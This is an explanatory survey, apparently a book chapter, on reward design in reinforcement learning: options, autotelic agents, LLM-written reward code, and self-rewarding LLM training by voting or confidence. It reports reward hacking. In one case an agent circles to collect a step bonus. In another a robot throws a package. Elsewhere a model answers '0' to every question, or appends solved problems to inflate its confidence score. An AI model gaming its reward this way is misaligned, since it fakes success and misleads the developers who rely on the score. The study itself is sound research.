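The stopping value z depends on how the agent estimates the value of a state. It describes each state by features x₁, x₂ and so on, such as "in the hallway", and adds them up with learned weights: v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … . The subtask for feature i uses the same estimate but replaces the weight wᵢ with a more optimistic one, bᵢ:

z(s) = v(s) + (bᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

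The second term, the bonus for stopping where the feature is present, prepares the agent for times when that feature is unusually valuable. Without it, the subtask would be much the same as the main task and teach the agent nothing new.

This would solve the problem of the two-door room, in which the robot took 15 steps to reach its goal instead of 9. Suppose the feature is "in a doorway", so the worker gets the same bonus, B, at either door. The near door is 3 steps away and leaves 12 to the goal, for a total of B − 15. The far door is 5 steps away and leaves 4, for a total of B − 9, so the worker takes the far door. Dietterich's programmer had to guess what each door was worth, but here the numbers come from the agent's own value estimates, which experience with the task reward can correct.

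The bonus affects only how the agent learns the option. When the agent plans, it uses a model that predicts the task reward the option will collect, excluding the bonus. Dietterich's two tables kept pseudo-rewards away from the manager for the same reason.

Sutton and colleagues compared four sources of options in a grid of four rooms, where each step into a grey area gave a reward of −1 and the agent often slipped in the wrong direction. Of the four, reward-respecting options, which often went round the grey area, made planning fastest. Options that took the shortest path to a hallway were second, and options based on the layout of the rooms were third. Options from the option-critic were last, even though they were trained on the task reward. The option-critic has no stopping bonus, and it rarely produced four distinct, useful options. It also learned good behaviour only in the states it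 usually visited, while the planner considered all states. Planning with single-step actions was slow at first but finished with a slightly higher estimated value than planning with any of the options, though the difference may not be significant.

In their two-room example, the option went round the grey area with a bonus weight of 1 but straight through it with a weight of 100. Because the discount rate is 0.99, each step of delay reduces the bonus by about 1%, which is about 0.01 with a weight of 1 and nearly 1 with a weight of 100. The larger loss is about the same as the penalty for a step in the grey area, so a large enough bonus outweighs the designers' reward. Planning was still quick with a weight of 10, which gives designers some margin for error.

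Like potential-based shaping, this method cannot correct a task reward that is wrong. The experiments were also small, with 72 cells in the two-room world, and the researchers chose the hallway features themselves.

### From subtasks to the Oak architecture

Sutton and colleagues treat subtasks as the first step in a sequence they call STOMP, for SubTask, Option, Model and Planning. The agent sets itself a subtask and learns an option that solves it. It then learns a model of what the option does and uses the model to plan. The steps ran one after another in their experiments, but Sutton and colleagues want a long-lived agent to run them all at once.

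The next step is to let the agent choose the features as well. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski outlined a design for this in 2022, called Oak, for Options and Knowledge. The agent would construct its own features, turn some of them into subtasks, and learn and plan as before. It would then construct new features, guided by how useful earlier ones had been in learning and planning.

An Oak agent would invent its own subgoals, but the task reward would still be part of every subtask and would help determine which subgoals the agent kept. In 2022 the design still lacked several parts, including a good way to choose which states to plan from.

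### Agents that invent their own goals

Some researchers remove the task reward altogether. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it sets its own goals and produces its own learning signals. Such an agent is meant to acquire a broad range of skills, as a child does in play, without anyone listing them in advance. It repeatedly picks a goal, tries to reach it, scores the attempt and updates its policy. In the simplest versions, the designers supply the possible goals and the scoring rule, and the agent only chooses which goal to pursue. A full version learns the possible goals, the scoring rule and how to choose among the goals.

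The scoring rule depends on the kind of goal. If the goal is a target z for certain features φ(s) of the state, such as the position of a block, the reward can be based on the distance D between them:

R(s) = −αD(φ(s), z), or R(s) = 1 if D(φ(s), z) < ε and 0 otherwise.

The first version rewards all progress toward the goal, while the second rewards only reaching it. Both ignore whatever φ leaves out. If φ records only the block's position, a robot arm that knocks over a cup while moving the block still earns full reward.

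When a goal is given in words, such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", the agent needs a classifier to decide whether the state matches the sentence. It can learn one from descriptions of its own earlier attempts. For image goals, some agents learn to estimate how many steps separate two states and earn reward as that number falls. Others have no explicit target and practise a set of numbered skills. A second network predicts from the resulting states which skill is in use, and the agent earns more reward when the skill is easy to identify. This makes the skills distinct, but the agent earns nothing extra for making them useful. As agents learn more of their own scoring, more errors can enter it, and the policy will learn to exploit them unless something outside the agent reveals them.

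An autotelic agent also has to avoid wasting time on goals that are trivial or impossible. One approach is to choose goals of medium difficulty, but luck can fool it. If an agent tries to make a coin land heads, it succeeds half the time and never improves, so the goal looks permanently suitable. Measuring learning progress avoids this, as it did for the random lamp in Schmidhuber's work on curiosity. One version that Colas and colleagues describe gives each goal the score

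(1 − success rate) × learning progress,

where learning progress is the size of the recent change in the success rate. If a goal's success rate has just risen from 30% to 50%, it scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The coin goal scores close to zero, provided that the agent measures its success rate over enough attempts to even out the luck. Because a fall in the success rate counts as much as a rise, the agent also returns to skills it has begun to forget.

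Most of these agents can choose only goals that resemble what they have already experienced. An agent called IMAGINE can invent less familiar goals by recombining words. If it knows about growing plants and about blue objects, it can set itself the goal of growing a blue plant, even if it has never seen one. Language models later made it much easier to invent goals in this way.

With no task reward, it is hard to tell whether such an agent is doing well. A high score on its own goals may only mean that it chose easy ones or scored itself generously. Colas and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the world it has explored, how it does on goals held back from training, and how quickly it learns a task that someone else sets. They accept that all of these depend on people's partly subjective judgement of what is worth testing. Ideally, they say, people would set goals for the trained agent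 and look for what it is good at.

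## Language models that write reward functions as code, 2023 to 2026

A reward function is usually a short computer program, so a language model that can write code can write one. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were not optimal. The paper's system, also called Eureka, uses the language model GPT-4 to do most of this work, and most later systems are variations on Eureka.

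### The Eureka loop

GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, such as "open the cabinet door", and the part of the simulator's code that defines the state and the actions. It then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a new policy on each one and rates the policies with a task score, F, which people wrote in advance. GPT-4 then receives the function whose policy scored highest and writes 16 revised versions for the next round. Each run has five rounds and produces 80 functions. Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, for a total of 400 functions.

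Between rounds, GPT-4 also receives a summary of how the task score and each term of the reward changed during training, because the task score alone doesn't explain why a policy failed. For instance, if a bonus for touching the door handle stayed at zero, GPT-4 can rewrite the reward so that the robot earns part of the bonus from further away.

In symbols, the search looks for

R* = arg max F(A(R)),

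where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm A produces from the reward R. This has the same two levels as the optimal reward problem of 2009, but the candidates are now programs instead of sets of four numbers. The policy doesn't train on F directly because F is often too sparse. In 20 of Eureka's 29 tasks, which require two robot hands, F is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%, but the 83% (24 tasks) includes some on which Eureka only matched the experts. Eureka was at a disadvantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards. However, it also had the advantage of being able to try hundreds of functions and keep the one that did best on the same score used for the comparison.

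*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses human feedback where Eureka uses a score. GPT-4 writes a reward function from a compact description of the environment, the system trains a policy on it, and a user watches videos of the result and says what to change. When the researchers asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, the instruction left open which way up it should be, and one comment was enough to clarify this. Even without feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as expert ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. A person can notice faults that nobody thought to include in a score, but could hardly watch videos of 400 policies for every task.

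### A reward for walking in circles

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied what goes wrong in generated reward code. In one of its tasks, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, the language model used in most of the experiments, wrote a reward function that gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

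This simplified example combines that term with one-time bonuses from another of Haiku's functions:

```python
def reward(event, action, state):
    r = 0.0
    if event == "reached goal":
        r += 1.0
    if event == "picked up key" and not state["had_key"]:
        r += 0.2
        state["had_key"] = True
    if event == "opened door" and not state["door_opened"]:
        r += 0.25
        state["door_opened"] = True
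    if action == "forward":
        r += 0.02        # no limit on how often this pays
    return r
```

Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 300 steps, and a direct solution takes 30 steps, 20 of them forward. An agent walking in a tight circle alternates between moving forward and turning.

| Behaviour | Generated reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight for the key, door and goal | 1.85 | 1 |
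| Circles for all 300 steps | 3.00 | 0 |
| Circles for 270 steps, then solves the task | 4.55 | 1 |

The agent can collect the key and door bonuses only once, but nothing limits the bonus for moving forward. If the task score is the success rate, an agent that circles for the whole episode scores zero, and Eureka's loop would drop this function in favour of any candidate whose policy reached the goal. An agent that wasted 270 steps before reaching the goal would still get a full score. Designers who care about speed would have to include it in the score.

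These totals ignore discounting. With γ = 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues used, the direct solution is worth about 1.5 and circling about 1.0, so circling is no longer the better policy. An agent may still settle on circling, because it earns the forward bonus from its first steps but must find the key and open the door before it can reach the goal.

### Diagnosis and repair

Wang and colleagues tested generated reward functions on nine grid worlds and four simulated robots, and found two recurring faults. Some functions gave a bonus at every step. Others represented the environment incorrectly, for example by using the number for "turn left" as a direction of movement. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

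The repair method trains an agent on the function for 500 episodes, then checks the results against simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns of possible reward hacking. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. Haiku receives its old code, the training figures, the warnings and a list of common faults, and can revise the function up to three times.

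In one DoorKey run, Haiku's first reward function included a bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of test episodes. Haiku then replaced this bonus with a reward for progress across the grid, which raised the success rate to 67%. A further revision raised it to 78%. The final version used progress only to detect when the agent was stuck, and the agent reached 99%. Part of that last increase probably came from longer training, because the final agent trained for 3,000 episodes.

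Average success rates over ten runs show where repair helped:

| Task | No added reward | Haiku's first attempt | After repair | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

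On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward. Diagnosis also accounted for less of the large gains on DoorKey and KeyCorridor than it appears from the table. When Haiku received only the training figures and a request to improve the function, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list of common faults but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. Most of the benefit on KeyCorridor therefore came from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong.

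Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the first attempt received the same list and a complete description of the environment. They ran it on both tasks with Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Repair raised Opus 5's success on KeyCorridor from 84.2% to 99.9% but lowered Haiku's from 52.1% to 46.5%, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No function in this test misused the environment's interface, so a fuller description can prevent at least this kind of fault.

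Choosing the best of several functions was a strong alternative. When Haiku wrote three functions independently and the researchers kept the one that did best in a short trial, success on DoorKey rose from 58.3% to 92.3%. This gain makes sense because the functions varied so much. When agents trained on five DoorKey functions, using five random seeds per function, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

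Both selection and diagnosis need a meaningful measure of success. The same rules failed on a running robot and a hopping robot, whose tasks have no point at which they count as solved. The program always recorded a success rate of zero, while the running robot's average reward was around 2,000, so it warned of reward hacking in every round. Haiku responded by removing useful reward terms. A replacement rule that checked for falling or stagnant returns stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve performance.

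### Larger and cheaper searches

Eureka revises only the best function from the latest round, so it can lose a good function if the next round produces nothing as good. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every function in a tree with its training results. A search algorithm decides which branch to extend, balancing functions that have scored well against branches it has rarely tried. The language model may then change a function's terms or weights, combine it with a high-scoring function from elsewhere in the tree, reason from the history of its branch, or try a different approach. The model also estimates how likely each function is to produce an expert-level policy. This estimate helps early in the search, when task scores are often close to zero, and counts for less later.

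Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, keep the five best reward functions found so far and give the language model three roles. As Explorer it proposes unusual rewards, as Guardian it makes small changes to stabilise the best one, and as Evolver it combines two good ones. The early rounds mostly use the Explorer, and the last round uses only the other two roles.

Both papers report an average on which the policy trained with the sparse task score gets 0 and the one trained with the human-written reward gets 1. The improvements look large partly because much of the average comes from a single task, opening a cabinet. In Gao and colleagues' results, the human-written reward scored only 0.11 on this task and the sparse reward 0.04. RF-Agent's 0.79 therefore enters the average as (0.79 − 0.04)/(0.11 − 0.04), or nearly 11, compared with 1 for the human-written reward. The last column below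 gives the averages without this task.

| Comparison | System | All tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues, using Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The order stays the same, but the gaps are much smaller. The search method matters more with a weaker model. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. Even without the cabinet task, the averages are about 1.25 and 0.83.

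All these systems have to train a policy for every reward function they test. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces this training for a robot that must cross a crowd. The first stage trains no policies and checks whether a candidate reward ranks recorded trips in the same order as a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions. The second stage trains small policies for 8,000 steps, and the last trains full policies for 10 million steps.

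The robot reached its destination in 93.2% of trials, compared with 86.7% for Eureka and 89.4% for the human-designed reward in an established navigation system. It collided with people in 4.5% of trials, compared with 7.9% for the human-designed reward. But the share of time it spent in the paths people were about to take rose from about 4% to 8%, and the first-stage rule did not count this kind of intrusion.

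Checking a reward against recorded trips can also miss faults that don't show up in the recordings. If none of the recorded robots drives in circles to collect a bonus, a reward that encourages circling can still rank all the recordings correctly. The fault appears only when a policy trains on the reward, so EvoNav depends on its later stages to find it.

### When the task score misses the point

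Eureka can produce a bad policy even when its search works perfectly. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks to a package, stands behind it, maintains contact and pushes it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package, which counted as a success because the task score measured only whether the package arrived.

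A reward function that encourages throwing can therefore beat one that encourages careful pushing. The statistics GPT-4 receives between rounds may not reveal the problem, because they give numbers for the reward's terms but don't describe how the robot moves. A longer search finds functions that score higher, but it doesn't favour careful pushing if throwing scores just as well.

Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, replaces the score used to select reward functions with a model's judgement of videos. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, writes reward functions and rates videos of each trained robot on each subtask from 0 to 1. RDA selects the function with the highest average rating. In one round, the robot moved the box by leaning its torso against it, and GPT-5 gave it 0.5 for placing both hands on the box. GPT-5 then revised the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward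 by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so a robot that used only one hand would no longer earn anything for moving the box.

On this task, RDA's robot delivered the package reliably from early in the search, while its rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Over four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two systems were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.87.

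GPT-4.1 produced these ratings from videos of the finished policies, so they show only that one OpenAI model's judgments mostly matched another's choices. Human ratings would have been a stronger check. GPT-5 can also rewrite the subtasks between rounds, which may make scores from different rounds hard to compare. In the package example, the revision made the standard stricter, but the method doesn't prevent revisions that loosen it.

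Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, go further by having the model write code for the selection score. They point out that Eureka cannot define its own measure of good performance. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a model reads a description of the robot and the task and writes three separate programs that rank the trained policies. The programs then choose the best policy by majority vote.

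Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks. LEARN-Opt's best run was comparable to Eureka's or better, but each system's average run did worse than the simulator's standard reward on every task. The researchers identified the best runs using measures they had written themselves, such as the robot's forward speed. A designer without such a measure would not know which of the ten runs to keep, and would on average do better with the standard reward.

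### Writing rewards for another learner

In all these systems, the language model writes rewards for a separate network that controls the robot. The combined system produces its own reward, but the language model does not learn from it. If GPT-4 writes a function that is easy to exploit, the robot's policy may earn a high return, but GPT-4's weights do not change. The function also gains no advantage in Eureka's search, which ranks functions by task score rather than by the return they produce. Chang and colleagues make this separation explicit for R2E, where the task score is used to select among rewards and the learning algorithm neither observes nor optimises that score.

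The separation disappears if a model trains on a reward it writes for itself. For example, a model that writes a test for its own answers and learns from the results could raise its score by giving better answers or by writing an easier test. Training on that score would reinforce both.

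## Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves, 2025 to 2026

Language models usually learn to solve maths problems from examples with known answers. The model writes several solutions, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. This reward is hard to game, but someone has to supply the answers, and nobody may have them for the hardest problems. In 2025 researchers began to train models without known answers, rewarding them for giving the same answer across several attempts or for being confident. Accuracy often rose about as fast as it does with known answers, but if training went on long enough, it usually fell again while the reward stayed high.

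### Votes and confidence

The voting reward comes from *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model samples N solutions to a problem x, and the most common final answer becomes the target:

r(x, yᵢ) = 1 if solution yᵢ ends in the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

If 9 of 16 solutions give the answer 12, those nine earn 1 and the other seven earn 0, whether or not 12 is correct. Most of these systems train with a method called GRPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. Here the average is 9/16, so training makes the nine solutions more likely and the seven less likely. If all 16 agree, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it does not suit essays or advice, which a model has to grade instead.

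A majority vote over a model's answers is usually more accurate than a single answer, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), rewarding the model for matching the vote should help as long as the vote remains more accurate.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence instead. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and it first assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary V. Their method, Intuitor, measures how far these probabilities are from uniform and averages over the solution:

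r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(|y|·|V|)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(|V| · pₜ(j))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the solution, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at position t, and KL(U ‖ pₜ) measures how far pₜ is from the uniform distribution U. The formula does not include the correct answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a reward of 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

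Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 maths problems with each kind of reward and tested it on maths and programming:

| Reward | MATH-500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Known answers | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Confidence | 61.2% | 15.3% |

In maths, rewarding answers by vote worked as well as rewarding known correct answers, and rewarding confidence worked almost as well. Only the confidence reward improved programming. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its rewarding the whole solution instead of just the last line. Some early gains have little to do with reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 9% to 53% on MATH-500 with the confidence reward, but before training it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format used for the test.

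### What voting does to a single question

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.6. That answer will win nearly every vote among a large number of the model's samples, and each win makes the model more likely to give it again. If the model instead gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and the right one with probability 0.3, the same process favours the wrong answer.

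He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how fast this happens. If training ran until it found the best policy for the current vote, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous policy, the winning answer's probability p would become

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β at about 1.44, e^(1/β) is 2, so each round doubles the odds of the winning answer:

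| Round | Right answer leads: its probability | Wrong answer leads: its probability | Wrong answer leads: right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

In the second case the reward rises as accuracy falls, which is the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues call hackable.

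A real training step moves only part of the way to p′. He et al. prove that the favourite's probability still converges to 1, provided that the same answer keeps winning and every step makes it more likely. The solutions that lead to the favourite keep their original proportions relative to one another and all others disappear, so the model ends up with a subset of the solutions it could already write for that question.

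They also trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the answer the model started with, right or wrong. On two it replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and on one it did the opposite.

Taking more samples helps only with close votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in a vote. The first is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. The second arises when the model's most likely answer is wrong, in which case more samples make that answer win more reliably. Errors of the second kind are generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, so the paper's method makes training more cautious where votes are noisy but doesn't address them.

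### One answer for every question

In June 2025, Zhang, Yao and colleagues pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model rewarded by majority vote could exploit the reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions, with a vote among 16 samples per question. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

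The paper includes two of the model's outputs from step 846. One question asks how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model correctly works out that it needs 68.4 grams of sugar. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derives the correct formula. In both cases it then gives 0 as its final answer. All the samples agree, so both outputs earn the full reward of 1.

He and colleagues' theorem does not explain this, because it treats each question separately and would leave each with its own favourite answer. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so training it to answer 0 to one question makes 0 slightly more likely for the others. Giving the same answer to every question is also the easiest way to make all the samples agree. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that voting and shared weights together drive a model towards one answer regardless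 of the question. It also proves that this failure goes away if training skips the tokens of the final answer and reinforces only the reasoning. But the majority vote still determines the reward, so a wrong majority would reinforce wrong reasoning.

Whether the model collapses depends on the number of training problems, as would be expected if shared weights are to blame. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 maths problems. Performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. By the end of training, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

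*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation in which a small push towards one answer on all questions grows as the questions reinforce one another. Collapse sets in above a critical number of questions, which is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the coupling between questions. Halving the coupling therefore allows about four times as many questions before collapse. Models that start out confident do not collapse. Ding tested the mechanism in a small neural network, where removing the direction of change that the questions shared prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse again.

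### Collapse in longer runs

With the full set of about 17,000 problems, He and colleagues found that rewards based on voting at first worked as well as or better than rewards based on known answers on three competition benchmarks. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five self-defined rewards with different batch sizes, sampling temperatures, numbers of samples and penalties for moving away from the starting model. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems.

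The model collapsed in different ways under different rewards. One reward was the probability of the whole solution, the product of its token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token solution scores 0.35 and a 100-token solution scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short solutions. Two other rewards favoured low average uncertainty per token, so the model padded its solutions with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Voting and Intuitor's confidence reward deteriorated more slowly and did not collapse during the first pass.

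Zhao and colleagues found their confidence reward stable as long as the model being trained also computed the score. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its confidence score, but its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer prevented this exploit in their experiments. That does not seem to be enough in general, because Rahman and colleagues saw the confidence reward collapse in every setting they tried, including after about 200 steps in a model specialised in maths.

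How well voting worked depended heavily on the starting model. He and colleagues found that when a Qwen model had already learned from worked reasoning, its vote-based rewards agreed with the true rewards more than 80% of the time throughout training. Agreement fell almost to zero by step 200 for a similar model without that preparation, and by step 40 for a Llama model. Rahman and colleagues found that voting improved only the maths-specialised Qwen model. They then prepared a Llama model on 43,500 maths problems. Voting improved it substantially if this preparation included full reasoning, but not if it included only the final solutions. The gains were larger when the preparation also included a large body of mathematical text.

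He and colleagues used the collapse to test a model's potential. They counted the training steps until fewer than 1% of the model's vote-based rewards matched the true ones. Among seven models, those that took longest to reach that point also gained the most from training with known answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. Their definition compares the vote-based rewards with the true ones, although they say the test needs no known answers. Without known answers, a developer would mainly see a reward close to its maximum.

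### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) starts from the finding that rewarding another Qwen model for agreeing with its own most common answer raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, measured by a vote among 64 samples. This gain is hard to explain by looking at each question separately, because training that only strengthened the most common answer to each question would hardly change the outcome of the vote.

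Their explanation is that questions affect one another through the shared weights. Each training step combines the weight changes from hundreds of questions. In a typical batch, a question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong vote does little damage by itself. The damage depends on whether the errors from many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction. Together, 256 errors of equal size add up to about 16 times the size of one if their directions are unrelated, but 256 times if they all point the same way.

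Let R be the size of the misdirected part of a training step, relative to the step that known answers would produce. Wilson and colleagues show that

R² = ε · (sₑ²/s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g],

where B is the number of questions, ε is the share with wrong votes, and sₑ and s_g are the typical sizes of one question's error and of its correct contribution. The alignments ρₑ and ρ_g measure how far errors and correct contributions point the same way across questions. Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, B is 256, the two sizes are equal and ρ_g is 0.02, about what they measured in one model. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.22. If their alignment is 0.2, R is 0.89. Larger batches shrink R towards zero in the first case but not in the second.

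To test this, they compared the direction of training under several rewards, using the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the last column below, 1 means the same direction as training with rewards based on known answers. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from those for known answers | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
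| Known answers, some rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Known answers, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Known answers, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Intuitor's confidence reward | not comparable | 0.902 |

The length rule marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. It did far more damage than flipping labels at random at the same error rate, because its errors followed a pattern. The errors from majority voting had no measurable pattern and did almost no harm. In all five models tested, the vote's direction matched that of known answers, within the margin of error.

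This is compatible with the later collapse of Rahman and colleagues' model, which came after about 500 steps. Wilson and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and reported results only up to step 20. Answering 0 is an error in the same direction on every question, so once the habit takes hold, a larger batch will not cancel it. Wilson and colleagues' run already showed small signs of drift. Over nine steps, the errors added up slightly faster than random ones would, and by step 20 the share of solutions with a readable final answer had fallen from 84% to 75%.

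Wilson and colleagues recommend choosing fresh and varied questions, since errors could accumulate if the same ones keep coming back. In He and colleagues' experiments, however, repeating a small set hundreds of times was safest. Another of their experiments suggests how both could be right. They chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong, and after 100 steps the vote was wrong on all of them. The errors had become permanent, as Wilson and colleagues would expect. Yet the model improved on two competition benchmarks, so the damage had not spread to other problems.

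### Keeping other answers in play

Rewarding variety as well as agreement can prevent collapse. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong the reward for variety has to be. They first consider a single question with n possible answers. The model's reward is the probability that another sample will agree with its answer, plus a term of strength c that pulls it towards giving all answers equal probability. If c is below 1/n, the model almost always commits to whichever answer was most likely at the start. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it gives every answer the same probability, which is also useless. Between these limits, the outcome depends on the model's initial probabilities. With ten answers, the limits are 0.1 and about 0.28.

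For actual training, they add a bonus for rare answers, equal to −c·log(share of samples with that answer). Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each of the seven earns 1 + c·log(8/7), and the eighth earns c·log 8. The eighth earns more if c is greater than 1/log 7, or about 0.514.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer by step 200. With c at 0.6, at most 2% collapsed. When they added the same bonus after GRPO rescaled the voting rewards instead of before, 62% to 77% collapsed, because a bonus added at that point has to be two to three times as strong.

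With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71% of the problems, compared with 56% without it. But single samples, which reflect ordinary use, were correct only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question, a term that treats all answers alike never changes their order. If a wrong answer leads the right one by 0.5 to 0.3, the bonus can keep the right answer available but cannot move it ahead of the wrong one.

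### Votes from another model

Adding a second model can change which answer wins, because the two models may favour different answers. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models side by side and rewards each for matching the other's majority vote. In a simplified version with one right and one wrong answer, a model that learns from its own votes ends up right only if its probability of answering correctly starts above 0.5. Two models that learn at the same rate both end up right if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1. For example, a model that starts at 0.9 corrects one that starts at 0.2. But models that start at 0.6 and 0.3 both end up wrong, although the first would have ended up right by itself.

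Yang and colleagues paired Qwen models with Llama models of similar size and gave one model in each pair rephrased questions. These are average scores on seven tests of maths, programming and science:

| Model | Before training | Own votes | Other model's votes | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
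| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Training on the other model's votes gave slightly better results than training on known answers in every row. Its advantage over training on a model's own votes was much larger by the end of training, reaching about 22 percentage points on MATH-500 for both larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores behind the table differ by only two points on that test, so the own-vote score must come from before the collapse. A developer without known answers would have had little evidence for deciding when to stop training.

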